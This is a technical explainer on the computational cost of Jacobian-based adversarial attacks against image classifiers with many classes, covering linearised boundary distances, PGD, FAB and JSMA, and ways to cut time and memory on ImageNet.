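# Adversarial attacks on classifiers with thousands of classes: the cost of the Jacobian and the use of candidate classes

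## Classifiers, adversarial examples and the distance to a decision boundary

An adversarial attack on an image classifier searches for a small change to an image, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the classifier assign a wrong label. Researchers use such attacks mainly to measure how robust a classifier is. Some well-known attacks choose how to change the image by comparing how every class score responds to every input value. These responses form a matrix called the Jacobian, with one row per class. The matrix is small for ten classes, but for a thousand, recomputing it at each step can exhaust the available time or memory, so designers of attacks have mostly chosen to examine only some of the classes. What an attack loses by ignoring the other classes depends on distances, which are defined below.

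### Scores, labels and small changes

A classifier with K classes takes an input x of d numbers and returns K raw scores, called logits. For a colour image, d is the height times the width times three. The predicted label is the class with the highest logit. Classifiers usually also convert the logits into probabilities, but this preserves their order and so does not change the label. An adversarial example is an input x + δ, where δ is a change that gives some class other than the correct one the highest logit. The changed input must still be a valid image, with every pixel value in the permitted range.

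Two measures of the size of δ matter here. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so a limit on it lets an attack change every value slightly. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, give the customary limits for ImageNet, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, as 3.0 in l2 and 4/255 in l-infinity. For CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller images, the limits are 0.5 and 8/255. A change can meet the l-infinity limit and still exceed the l2 limit. For example, changing all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image by 4/255 gives an l2 norm of about 6.1, about twice the ImageNet l2 limit.

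An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives the input any wrong class. A targeted attack pushes the input towards one chosen class, the target class. An evaluator who wants any mistake can also run targeted attacks one after another and accept any wrong class that results. For example, Scionis and colleagues run each attack once without a target and then towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. These nine are the candidate classes, the competing classes that the attack examines. They include every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but omit 990 of the 999 on ImageNet.

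A fixed-budget attack accepts any successful δ within a set size limit, while a minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest δ that changes the decision. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, note that one run of a minimum-norm attack per image gives the success rate at every limit, whereas a fixed-budget attack has to be rerun for each limit. They also note that finding the true minimum is NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers. The size of the δ an attack finds is therefore an upper bound on the minimum, and nobody knows in general how loose that bound is.

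The usual summary of an evaluation is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. A stronger attack gives a lower figure. The supplement to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports robust accuracies for a range of ImageNet classifiers at the 4/255 limit, on 1,000 images. One ConvNeXt-S network labels 75.0% of the unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy falls to 56.1% after 100 steps of projected gradient descent, a standard fixed-budget attack, and to 53.6% after AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks. So projected gradient descent failed on at least 25 images for which a successful change existed.

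Such misses can change a comparison between models. In the same table, a wide residual network beats a small XCiT transformer by 48.4% to 46.0% under projected gradient descent but loses to it by 42.4% to 43.1% under AutoAttack. Rankings can also depend on the perturbation limit. When Scionis and colleagues varied the l-infinity limit, all ten of their ImageNet models moved by at least two places.

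### The Jacobian and the linearised distance

The gradient of a logit with respect to the input is a list of d numbers, one per input value, each giving the rate at which the logit changes as that value increases. The Jacobian is the K by d matrix whose row k is the gradient of class k's logit. A small change δ to the input changes logit k by approximately the dot product of row k and δ, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

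The decision boundary between the current class and a competing class is the set of inputs at which their two logits are equal. If the classifier is linear, every such boundary is flat. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes the region assigned to the current class as a polyhedron containing the input, so the smallest successful change is a straight step to the nearest face. In a neural network, the boundaries are curved. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) calls the exact distance to these boundaries intractable and uses an estimate instead.

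To derive the estimate, write g(x) for the logit gap, the current class's logit minus the competing class's. Write w for the gradient of that gap, which is the current class's row of the Jacobian minus the competing class's row. A first-order expansion treats the gap as linear near x:

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + w·δ

The gap is zero at the boundary, so a step δ that reaches it must satisfy w·δ = −g(x). The goal is to find the shortest such step.

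In the l2 norm, a step of given length lowers the gap most when it points directly against w. It then lowers the gap by its own length times the l2 norm of w. The length needed is therefore

g(x) / ‖w‖₂

In the l-infinity norm each input value may move by up to some amount ε, and the best use of that freedom is to move every value by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the gap. The total reduction is ε times the sum of the absolute entries of w, which is the l1 norm of w. The ε needed is

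g(x) / ‖w‖₁

An l2 attack divides the logit gap between two classes by the l2 norm of w, the difference between the two classes' gradients, and an l-infinity attack divides it by the l1 norm. Elsayed and colleagues prove that, for any norm on the step, the right divisor is the dual norm of w, defined as the largest value of w·v over all steps v of length one. If the step has an lp norm, the dual is the lq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The quotient is the linearised distance, and DeepFool is an attack built on it.

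Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, interpret the logit gap in the formula as the amount an attack must close and the gradient norm as the rate at which a step closes it. A competing class with a large gap can therefore still be the quickest to reach if its gradient norm is large enough.

### When the runner-up is not the nearest class

Take a linear classifier with two input values and three classes, and an input whose current class is A.

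| Class | Logit | Row of the Jacobian | Logit gap | l2 norm of gradient difference | Linearised distance (l2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (current) | 10 | (2.4, 0.4) | – | – | – |
| B | 9 | (2.1, 0.0) | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| C | 7 | (0.0, 2.2) | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Reaching C takes a shorter step than reaching B, even though B has the second-highest logit. The rows of A and B are nearly the same, so most changes to the input raise or lower both logits together. These rows differ by (0.3, 0.4), which has norm 0.5, so closing the gap of 1 between the logits takes a step of length 2. The rows of A and C differ by (2.4, −1.8), which has norm 3, and a step of length 1 is enough. That step is (−0.8, 0.6), which brings A and C level at 8.32 and leaves B at 7.32. Bringing B level with A takes the step (−1.2, −1.6).

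For a minimum-norm attack, aiming at B doubles the size of the perturbation found. A fixed-budget attack may be affected more or not at all, depending on the budget. With a budget of 2.5, either target works. With a budget of 1.5, the attack on B fails, and an evaluator who tried only the runner-up would wrongly count the input as robust.

The order can also depend on the norm. In this example C is nearer in l-infinity as well, at about 0.71 against 1.43 for B. But suppose there are a hundred inputs, with the B difference of l2 norm 0.5 spread evenly over all of them and the C difference of l2 norm 3 on a single input. The l2 distances are still 2 for B and 1 for C, but the l1 norm of the B difference rises to 5, so the l-infinity distance is 0.2 for B and 1 for C. Ranking the classes by l2 distance would then give the wrong class for an l-infinity attack.

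This happens with ImageNet classifiers as well as toy ones. Melamed and colleagues show two ImageNet images on which AutoAttack failed but an attack targeting another class succeeded. That class ranked 18th by logit for one image and 52nd for the other.

One forward pass gives every logit, and so every gap, but computing the norms requires the rows of the Jacobian. An upper bound on the norm of a gradient difference could let the attack skip some rows. For example, if B is at distance 2 and C has a gap of 3, the attack could skip C if the norm for C were known to be below 1.5, because the distance to C would then be more than 2. Without such a bound, any unexamined class might be the nearest. Finding the nearest class for certain therefore seems to require every row of the Jacobian, and each row takes a backward pass.

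Even when every row of the Jacobian is computed, the "nearest" boundary is nearest only by a linear estimate. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) derives the l2 formula as the distance to a plane that touches the boundary, which is valid only for inputs close to the point of contact. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) compares the estimate with distances found by searching for actual boundary points. The estimate was well below the true distance except for inputs within 0.01 of the boundary. Searching along the direction indicated by the gradients gave much better distances, which suggests that the gradients give the direction more reliably than the formula gives the distance.

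For choosing a target, though, the ranking of the classes by distance matters more than the distances themselves. The formula may be off by a different factor for each class, which could change the ranking, so even a full Jacobian at the starting image does not prove which class is nearest. Attacks that recompute the Jacobian's rows as they move can correct some of the error, but they need more computation.

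Elsayed and colleagues also had to limit the number of Jacobian rows they computed, although they were training classifiers, not attacking them. Their training method penalises small linearised distances. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 they computed the distance to all nine other classes. On ImageNet they used only the other class with the highest logit, and reported that adding more classes increased the computation without improving the result. This is weak evidence about attacks, because a training method averages over many images and can probably tolerate missing the nearest class on some of them, while an attack that misses it may give the wrong answer for that image.

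### How many classes, and how many inputs

Five image datasets illustrate the range. The last column is K times d, the number of entries in the Jacobian for a single image.

| Dataset | K | Image size | d | Entries in the Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 7,840 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 30,720 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 307,200 |
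| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | about 151 million |
| ImageNet-21K | 21,841 | 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | about 3.3 billion |

MNIST consists of images of the handwritten digits 0 to 9. LeCun, Cortes and Burges recommend it in *The MNIST Database of handwritten digits* for trying out methods with little preparation. CIFAR-10 has ten categories, such as cats and trucks. CIFAR-100 has the same image size and ten times as many classes, so comparing the two isolates the effect of K. Its classes are also more alike. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, groups them into 20 superclasses of five, one of which contains maple, oak, palm, pine and willow trees. ImageNet photographs vary in size and are usually resized to 224 by 224. From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet-1K, the number of classes grows 100-fold and the number of input values per image grows 49-fold, which makes the Jacobian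 4,900 times as large.

Published robustness results become scarcer as the number of classes, K, grows. For l-infinity attacks, *VanillaBench* (2026) lists 98 models on CIFAR-10, 38 on CIFAR-100 and 30 on ImageNet-1K, taken from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores classifiers with AutoAttack.

The original release of ImageNet-21K has 21,841 classes, but later versions have fewer. ImageNet (2021) removed categories of people that might lead models to behave badly, and the copy of the Winter 2021 release on Hugging Face has 19,167 classes. The thousand classes of ImageNet-1K did not change. In *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses*, Ridnik, Noy and colleagues (2021) dropped every class with fewer than 500 images and kept 11,221, which still leaves a Jacobian of about 1.7 billion entries.

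Ridnik and colleagues also point out that the labels overlap. "Chair" and "furniture" are separate classes, and a picture of a chair may carry either label. This is a problem for an untargeted attack, since changing the prediction from "chair" to "furniture" would count as a success although the new label is true. They also considered training methods that need a separate gradient for each class, and judged the computation infeasible at 11,221 classes. These gradients are taken with respect to the network's weights, not its input, but their number grows with K in the same way.

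## Why the full Jacobian becomes expensive: time and memory

Libraries such as PyTorch and JAX compute derivatives by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation in the network's computation. Its two modes, reverse and forward, both return the product of the Jacobian and a vector rather than the full matrix. An attack that needs the full matrix has to assemble it from these products, one row or one column at a time.

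### One row per backward pass

Think of the network as a chain of L layers, each taking the output of the layer before it. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the network is the product of the layers' own Jacobians:

J = J_L · … · J_2 · J_1

Reverse mode, or backpropagation, first runs the network forwards and stores the intermediate values, because the layers' Jacobians depend on them. It then takes a list u of K numbers, one weight for each logit, and multiplies from the left: u times J_L, the result times J_(L−1), and so on down to J_1. At each stage it handles a single vector, which is much cheaper than multiplying the matrices together. The final result has d entries and equals

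u_1 · (row 1) + u_2 · (row 2) + … + u_K · (row K)

A backward pass therefore returns one weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows, with weights the attacker chooses. A weight of 1 for class k and 0 for all others gives row k. A weight of 1 for the current class and −1 for a competing class, with 0 for the rest, gives w, the gradient of the logit gap between them, so computing the linearised distance to one class takes one backward pass instead of two. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) points out that the program can compute such a sum without forming the Jacobian.

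Computing all K rows separately takes K backward passes. Each pass returns d numbers and the Jacobian has K × d entries, so fewer passes suffice only if the rows are related in some known way. The forward pass needs to run only once. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes how a program can store the intermediate values and then call the backward pass any number of times with different weights.

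Estimates of how much computation one pass takes vary. *A Review of Automatic Differentiation and its Efficient Implementation* (Margossian, 2018) gives an upper bound of four times the operations of the function. The JAX documentation puts the forward and backward passes together at about three times the function, and *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* puts them at about twice. The lowest figure probably fits an attack best, because an attack keeps the network's weights fixed and needs only the gradient with respect to the image. For each matrix multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass then does only one multiplication by the transpose, which takes the same amount of arithmetic. If a backward pass takes as much computation as a forward pass, a full Jacobian takes as much as 11 passes on CIFAR-10, 101 on CIFAR-100, 1,001 on ImageNet-1K and 21,842 on ImageNet-21K. Each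 pass also takes more computation on ImageNet, because the images are larger and the networks usually are too.

Forward mode multiplies the Jacobian from the right by a direction r in the space of images. It carries r through the network together with the image and returns J·r, a list of K numbers giving the rate at which each logit changes as the image moves along r. If r is 1 for a single input value and 0 for the rest, the result is one column of the Jacobian. Forward mode can discard intermediate values as it goes, so its memory use does not grow with the depth of the network. But computing the full matrix takes one pass for each of the d input values, or 150,528 passes for an ImageNet image.

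*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* gives formulas for the total time of each mode on a chain of layers as wide as the input. The ratio of forward-mode to reverse-mode time is exactly d/K, where d is the number of inputs and K the number of classes. Forward mode is therefore about 307 times slower on CIFAR-10, 151 times slower on ImageNet-1K and 7 times slower on ImageNet-21K. Reverse mode was also faster in a timing from PyTorch's *Jacobians, Hessians, hvp, vhp, and more*, which used a single layer with 2,048 inputs and 32 outputs. Reverse mode took 0.47 milliseconds and forward mode took 6.97. The difference was a factor of 15 rather than the 64 that d/K predicts, probably because fixed overheads make up much of the time in such a small computation.

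### Why projected gradient descent escapes

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, follows the gradient of a loss, which is a single number. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write its gradient as

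(p_y − 1) · (row y) + the sum over all other classes k of p_k · (row k)

where y is the correct class and p_k is the probability of class k. This is a weighted sum of rows, and so exactly what one backward pass returns. All K classes contribute to it, but K affects only the length of the list of weights and the size of the last layer. Croce and Hein's own variant of PGD, which forms part of AutoAttack, needs one forward and one backward pass per iteration for any number of classes.

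However, PGD computes only a weighted sum of the rows. This sum does not reveal the norms of the separate rows, so it cannot be used to identify the nearest class. In the three-class example of the previous section, A was the current class, B the runner-up and C the nearest class, with probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. The row of B therefore gets over seven times the weight of the row of C, and the gradient points 39 degrees away from the shortest route to B and 51 degrees away from the shortest route to C. A step of length 1 along the gradient leaves A ahead, with a logit of 7.57 against 6.96 for B and 6.47 for C, although a step of the same length straight towards C would have reached the boundary.

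The second step points more directly towards C. At the new point, the probability of C has risen to 0.18, and the gradient is within about 15 degrees of the direct route to C. PGD can therefore move towards the nearer class without identifying it, although this is not guaranteed in a real network. An attack that compares distances tries to identify the nearer class by computing the rows of the Jacobian.

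If a graphics card performs 1,000 passes per second through a network, a PGD attack that takes 100 steps on each of 1,000 images needs 200,000 passes, or 200 seconds. With the same number of steps and images, an attack that recomputes the full Jacobian at every step takes about 18 minutes for ten classes, 28 hours for a thousand and 25 days for 21,841.

### Can one backward pass return the whole matrix?

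Croce and Hein describe the cost differently in their paper on the Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack, which in its standard form compares the linearised distances to all classes. They write that a single backward pass can "in principle" compute the Jacobian, but that this becomes expensive when there are many classes. The claim about a single pass makes sense if it means a single call to the software. If a backward pass returns the gradient of one scalar, the claim is wrong, because that gradient has only d numbers and the Jacobian has K rows of d numbers each.

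PyTorch's documentation describes both methods for *torch.autograd.functional.jacobian*, which returns a full Jacobian. By default, the function calls the differentiation routine once per row. With the *vectorize* option, it makes only one call, with a batch of K weight lists. JAX's equivalent also uses a batch, in which the weight lists are the rows of an identity matrix, each picking out one class.

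Combining the backward passes into one batched call does not reduce the amount of arithmetic. If a layer multiplies by a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, backpropagating one vector through it takes a million multiplications. Backpropagating a thousand vectors takes a billion, whether the program processes them one at a time or all together.

A single backward pass can serve a whole batch of images but only one class. If a program sums the logits of class k over 50 images and differentiates the total, one pass returns row k of the Jacobian for all 50. PyTorch's tutorial uses this trick for networks that treat each input independently. It works because each image has its own pixels, so the 50 gradients stay separate. The gradients of two classes for the same image would be added together because they apply to the same pixels. To get them separately, the program needs a separate copy of the backward computation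 for each class.

Batching can still save a lot of time, at least on small functions. In JAX's documentation, taking 128 vectors back through a function took 70.5 milliseconds in a loop and 3.46 in one batched call. In PyTorch's tutorial, a 16-row Jacobian took 1.39 milliseconds row by row and 0.38 batched. JAX's function has only three inputs and four outputs, and PyTorch's is a single 16 by 16 layer, so the loops spent most of their time on overhead and left the hardware nearly idle. PyTorch's documentation also attributes the gain to less overhead and better use of the hardware. An attack on a large network with a batch of images already keeps the hardware fairly busy, so batching the classes as well probably saves much less.

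### How much memory the matrix takes

A number in the standard 32-bit format takes 4 bytes, which gives the following sizes for the finished Jacobian.

| Dataset | One image | Batch of 50 images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.03 MB | 1.6 MB |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 MB | 6.1 MB |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.2 MB | 61 MB |
| ImageNet-1K | 602 MB | 30 GB |
| ImageNet-21K | 13 GB | 658 GB |

The full Jacobian for a batch of 50 ImageNet-1K images needs more than the 24 GB of memory on a high-end consumer graphics card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090. If the program subtracts the Jacobian's rows from the current class's row and writes the differences to a new array, the memory needed doubles while it holds both arrays. Using 16-bit numbers would halve the memory needed, with some loss of accuracy.

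The stored intermediate values, known as activations, take up additional memory. Their size depends on the network and the batch but hardly on K, and a loop over the classes uses the same stored values for every row. When memory is short, programs sometimes store only some of the activations and recompute the others during the backward pass, a technique known as checkpointing. This suits a full Jacobian badly because a row-by-row loop has to repeat the recomputation for every class, which can nearly double the computation for each row.

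A batched call uses more memory at its peak than the table shows, because at every layer the program holds K gradients with respect to that layer's output. In ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, the first convolution outputs 64 channels of 112 by 112 values, or 802,816 numbers, over five times as many as the image has. A thousand gradients of that size take 3.2 GB for one image, while the finished Jacobian takes 0.6 GB, so the program can run out of memory even when the Jacobian itself would fit.

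The standard way to reduce memory use is to compute the Jacobian in chunks of rows. PyTorch's newer Jacobian function, *torch.func.jacrev*, has a setting for the number of rows to compute at a time. By default it computes all rows at once, and a value of 1 makes it compute them one by one in a loop. The documentation recommends that users who run into memory problems set a chunk size. With chunks of 50 rows, an ImageNet-1K Jacobian takes 20 calls, and the gradients at ResNet-50's first convolution take about 160 MB per image.

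SOLVAX's *Memory-bounded Jacobians*, the documentation of a third-party library built on JAX, gives a simple model of the trade-off. Computing the Jacobian in chunks of c rows takes about M_0 + c·M_1 of memory, where M_0 is fixed and M_1 is the memory per row. The time is about T_0 plus the number of chunks times T_1, the time per chunk. In this model, T_1 is constant, which is reasonable while the hardware has spare capacity. Once a chunk fills the hardware, doubling its size doubles T_1, so larger chunks no longer save time.

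### Keeping only the nearest class

Chunking reduces the memory needed for the computation, but these functions still return the full Jacobian. An attack that only has to find the nearest class does not need the whole matrix. It can go through the competing classes one at a time, using a single backward pass for each to compute w and then the linearised distance. It keeps w only if that distance is the smallest so far.

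This takes two arrays the size of the image, one for the best w and one for the current w. For ImageNet that is 1.2 MB per image, or 60 MB instead of 30 GB for a batch of 50, plus the activations. The size of these arrays does not depend on K, and the method works for both l2 and l-infinity attacks. But it still needs K − 1 backward passes, so it is no faster.

Time and memory are separate problems. JSMA, an early attack that changes a few pixels at a time, ran short of memory on ImageNet, but a program that discards each row of the Jacobian after using it would fit easily in memory and only be slow. An attack that has to compare many gradients in a single step can't discard a row until it has computed the rest.

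### Factoring through the last layer

Reducing the number of passes takes some relation between the rows, and most classifiers have one. Their last layer is linear: the earlier layers turn the image into D numbers, called features, and each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Write V for the K by D matrix of these weights, v_k for its row for class k, and H for the D by d Jacobian of the features with respect to the image. Then

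J = V · H

H has D rows, so D backward passes are enough to compute it, and every row of J can then be computed from H. Margossian discusses the general principle that a programmer can choose where to split a composite function to differentiate it efficiently. The application to attacks is derived from the chain rule, not from measurements.

For an l2 attack, the program does not even need to form the rows of J. Let c be the current class and k a competitor. The gradient difference is w = (v_c − v_k) · H, and its squared norm is

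‖w‖₂² = (v_c − v_k) · G · (v_c − v_k)ᵀ, where G = H · Hᵀ

G is a D by D Gram matrix, which holds the dot product of every pair of rows of H. Once the program has computed G, the norm for each class takes only a small calculation that does not involve the pixels.

For a Base-size Vision Transformer with 768 features and 21,841 classes, factoring reduces the number of backward passes by a factor of 28, from one per class to one per feature. Computing G takes about 89 billion multiplications, and computing all the norms takes another 13 billion. Together these equal about six forward passes through the network, at roughly 18 billion multiplications each. H occupies 462 MB per image, compared with 13 GB for the full Jacobian. Multiplying H by v_c − v_k for the chosen class gives the direction of the step.

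The method saves passes only when D is smaller than K, and saves many only when D is much smaller. On ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, the same transformer needs 768 passes instead of 1,000, but ResNet-50, with 2,048 features, would need about twice as many as without the method. On CIFAR-10, the method doesn't help ordinary networks because they have more than ten features. Even in the best case, it needs 768 passes at every step, compared with two for PGD.

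An l-infinity attack needs the l1 norm of w, which G does not determine, so the program has to multiply out every gradient difference in full. For 21,841 classes, this takes about 2.5 trillion multiplications, equivalent to about 140 forward passes. The program can do this in chunks and discard the results. The total is about 910 passes, which keeps most of the saving but requires more arithmetic and more careful handling of memory. The factorisation fails if the last step from features to logits is not linear, unless some earlier layer is narrow enough to split at.

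### Estimating every norm from random directions

The l2 distances depend only on the logit gaps and the norms. Each class has one norm, and each forward-mode pass returns one number per class. If the direction r is random, forward mode can estimate all the norms together.

Let the entries of r be independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, for example +1 or −1 with equal chance. The logit gap changes along r at the rate w·r. The average of (w·r)² is the squared norm of w, because the terms w_i²·r_i² average to w_i² and the cross terms w_i·w_j·r_i·r_j average to zero. One forward-mode pass gives J·r, and subtracting the entry for class k from the entry for the current class gives w·r for class k. Repeating this for m directions and averaging the squares estimates the squared norm. The same m passes provide the estimates for all competing classes.

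Numerical analysts have known this method for some time. *Stochastic Matrix-Free Equilibration* (2016) uses it, with random signs, to estimate the row norms of a matrix available only through its products with vectors. *Make the most of what you have* (2025) calls it the Johnson–Lindenstrauss row-norm estimator. According to *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026), it has a small root-mean-square error for every row, whereas a single large row can make a more general estimator inaccurate for all rows. This difference matters if one class has a much steeper gradient than the others. These works deal with matrices in general, so applying the method to logit gaps is again a derivation.

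In the three-class example, the gap between A and B changes at a rate of 0.7 along the direction (1, 1), and the gap between A and C changes at 0.6. Along (1, −1), the rates are −0.1 and 4.2. The mean squares are 0.25 and 9, which are the squares of the true norms, 0.5 and 3. The result is exact because two perpendicular directions span a two-dimensional space. With the first direction alone, the estimated distances would have been 1.4 for B and 5 for C, and the attack would have wrongly picked B.

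An image has 150,528 values, too many for any practical number of directions to cover the space, so the estimate has a random error. With m directions whose entries are normally distributed, the relative standard error of the squared norm is the square root of 2/m, and it is no larger with random signs. With 100 directions, the error is therefore about 14% for squared norms and about 7% for norms and the distances computed from them. According to JAX's documentation, each further direction takes about as much computation as one evaluation of the function. The estimate therefore takes about a tenth of the computation of the full Jacobian on ImageNet-1K and less than 1/200 on ImageNet-21K. The program also doesn't have to keep activations for a backward pass. It stores one number per class and direction, or 9 MB per image on ImageNet-21K.

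Even a 7% error matters, because the attack picks the smallest of many estimated distances, which favours classes whose distance the method has underestimated. With 100 normally distributed directions, the method will on average overestimate the norm by 22% or more for one class in a thousand, or about 22 classes per image on ImageNet-21K. A sensible attack would use the estimates only to shortlist classes, and then compute the exact gradient differences for, say, the 20 that appear nearest. This takes about 120 passes in total, still a small fraction of 1,000. The attack needs at least one of those backward passes anyway, because the random directions give only the length of w, not its direction.

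l-infinity attacks require the l1 norm, which squared slopes do not estimate, but a variant of the method can estimate it. If the entries of r follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails, the median of the absolute value of w·r equals the l1 norm of w. The median over 100 directions has a relative error of about 16%, more than twice the error for l2 norms, so the shortlist would have to be longer.

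Forward mode also has to be available for every operation in the network, and some operations may lack it, according to PyTorch's tutorial. If one does, an attacker can instead move the image a very small distance along r and measure how much the logits change. This needs only ordinary forward passes, though rounding errors limit its accuracy. With ten classes, neither method is needed, since ten backward passes give the exact Jacobian.

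All these savings apply to a single point. If the attack recomputes the distances as the image changes, it must repeat the 768 or 120 passes at every step. An attack needs these passes only once if it ranks the classes at the original image and then runs PGD towards the first few, but the ranking may no longer hold after the image has changed.

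## JSMA and FastJSMA: saliency maps on ImageNet

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes a few input values by a large amount. It measures a change by its l0 norm, the number of input values that differ from the original. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the attack and tested it on handwritten digits. Later researchers could not run it on ImageNet because of two separate computational obstacles, one from the number of input values and one from the number of classes. Accounts of the failure often don't distinguish between them.

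### The saliency map and the search over pairs

JSMA pushes an image towards a target class t. For each input value i it takes two numbers from the Jacobian of the logits:

a_i = entry i of the target's row

b_i = the sum of entry i over the rows of all other classes

If input i increases slightly, a_i is the rate at which the target's logit rises, and b_i is the rate at which the other logits rise in total. The attack wants the first to be positive and the second negative, so it defines the saliency of input i as

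S_i = a_i · |b_i| if a_i ≥ 0 and b_i ≤ 0, and S_i = 0 otherwise

Few inputs meet both conditions on their own, so Papernot and colleagues score pairs of inputs instead. The score of inputs p and q is

−(a_p + a_q) · (b_p + b_q)

provided that the first sum is positive and the second negative. In their example, one input has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Each fails one of the conditions, but together they have sums of 4.5 and −5.9 and score about 26.6. Larger groups would be more flexible still, but there are far more of them to search.

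At each step, the attack computes the Jacobian at the current image, finds the best pair of inputs, raises both to their maximum value and removes them from the search. It stops when the classifier predicts the target class or when the attack has changed as many inputs as the attacker allows. Another version lowers inputs instead of raising them.

Papernot and colleagues attacked 30,000 MNIST images, targeting all nine wrong digits for each. They allowed changes to at most 14.5% of the 784 inputs, which limited the attack to 56 steps. The attack reached its target in 97.1% of the 270,000 cases and changed about 32 inputs on average when it succeeded. The version that lowers input values succeeded in only 64.7% of a smaller set of cases.

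Each attack took less than a second, and Papernot and colleagues saw no reason why the method should do worse on larger networks. The slowest part of their program was building the saliency map from the Jacobian, rather than computing the Jacobian itself, and they wrote that the time this takes depends on the number of input values. Their formulas for the Jacobian use forward mode, which takes 784 passes on MNIST, whereas reverse mode takes ten.

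### The failure on ImageNet

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list JSMA with a success rate of 0% on ImageNet, but they did not measure this by running the attack. They recorded it as always failing because they put its pair search at 2^36 operations per step and say that success falls off dramatically without that search, though they give no numbers. Their network takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 values. The square of 268,203 is about 72 billion, close to 2^36, so their estimate counts every pair in both orders.

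This argument does not depend on the number of classes. The pair search would be equally infeasible for a ten-class classifier with images of the same size.

The pair search also takes a lot of memory if a program stores every score. A later version of CleverHans, the library whose JSMA code Carlini and Wagner adapted, builds a d by d array of scores, as does Torchattacks, a similar library for PyTorch. At 4 bytes per number, the array takes 2.5 MB for an MNIST image, 38 MB for a CIFAR image and 91 GB for a 224 by 224 ImageNet image. It is d/K times as large as the Jacobian, or 151 times as large on ImageNet-1K.

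A program can avoid the memory problem by going through the pairs in blocks and keeping only the best one so far, instead of storing every score. A 224 by 224 image has about 23 billion pairs, counted in both orders, and scoring each one takes one multiplication, two additions and a few comparisons. A forward pass through the Vision Transformer of the previous section takes about 18 billion multiplications, so the search is equivalent to a handful of passes, while the full Jacobian takes about a thousand. Graphics cards handle this kind of work less efficiently than matrix multiplication, but probably not by enough to make the search as slow as computing the full Jacobian.

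The program also doesn't have to score every pair. If input r has at least as high an a as input p and at least as low a b, replacing p with r can't lower the score of any pair that doesn't already contain r. So there is always a best pair in which neither input is beaten on both a and b by any input except possibly its partner. The program therefore only needs to consider inputs that are beaten on both by at most one other input, and it can find them by sorting the inputs by a and going down the list once. If a and b were independent, only about 24 of the 150,528 inputs would qualify on average, leaving fewer than 300 pairs. They are not independent in a real network, and in the worst case every input would qualify, but in typical cases the search need not be anywhere near as large as 2^36. This shortcut follows from the scoring formula and has not been timed here.

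### Two gradients instead of a thousand

Computing the full Jacobian takes one backward pass per class, but the formulas above use only a and b. Each of these is a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows, which a single backward pass can compute. Weights of 1 for the target and 0 for every other class give all the a_i, and swapping the 0s and 1s gives all the b_i. JSMA therefore needs two backward passes per step, whatever the number of classes. This is 5 times fewer than the full Jacobian needs on CIFAR-10, 50 times fewer on CIFAR-100 and 500 times fewer on ImageNet-1K. JSMA also stores two arrays the size of the image instead of the full Jacobian.

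Neither library makes use of this saving. CleverHans computes one gradient per class, stacks the results and adds up the non-target rows. Torchattacks runs K backward passes in a loop, sums all the rows and subtracts the target's. By default, it lets the attack change up to 10% of the inputs, which on ImageNet allows 7,527 steps and so 7.5 million backward passes for one image. At 1,000 passes per second, that would take about two hours, compared with 15 seconds for two passes per step. Torchattacks' version was clearly written for small datasets. If the user names no target, the code adds one to the true class number, modulo ten, so on ImageNet it would push every image towards one of the first ten classes.

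If the attack uses probabilities instead of logits, it needs only one backward pass. The probabilities of all classes add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero, and b_i = −a_i for every input. The saliency of an input is then a_i² if a_i is positive and zero otherwise. The score of a pair becomes (a_p + a_q)², and the best pair consists of the two inputs with the largest a. This removes both the search over pairs and the reason for it, since an input that raises the target's probability always lowers the total probability of the other classes.

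Papernot and colleagues state their formulas in terms of probabilities but ran the attack on the logits, because converting logits to probabilities produced extreme derivatives. They also note that the condition on the other classes matters only because the logits do not add up to 1. Their example of two complementary inputs could not occur with probabilities. Carlini and Wagner tested both versions on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and assigned both a 0% success rate on ImageNet. For the probability version, the computation needed for the pair search cannot justify that figure, because picking the two largest entries of one gradient gives the same result. They could have run this version on ImageNet, though it might not have succeeded.

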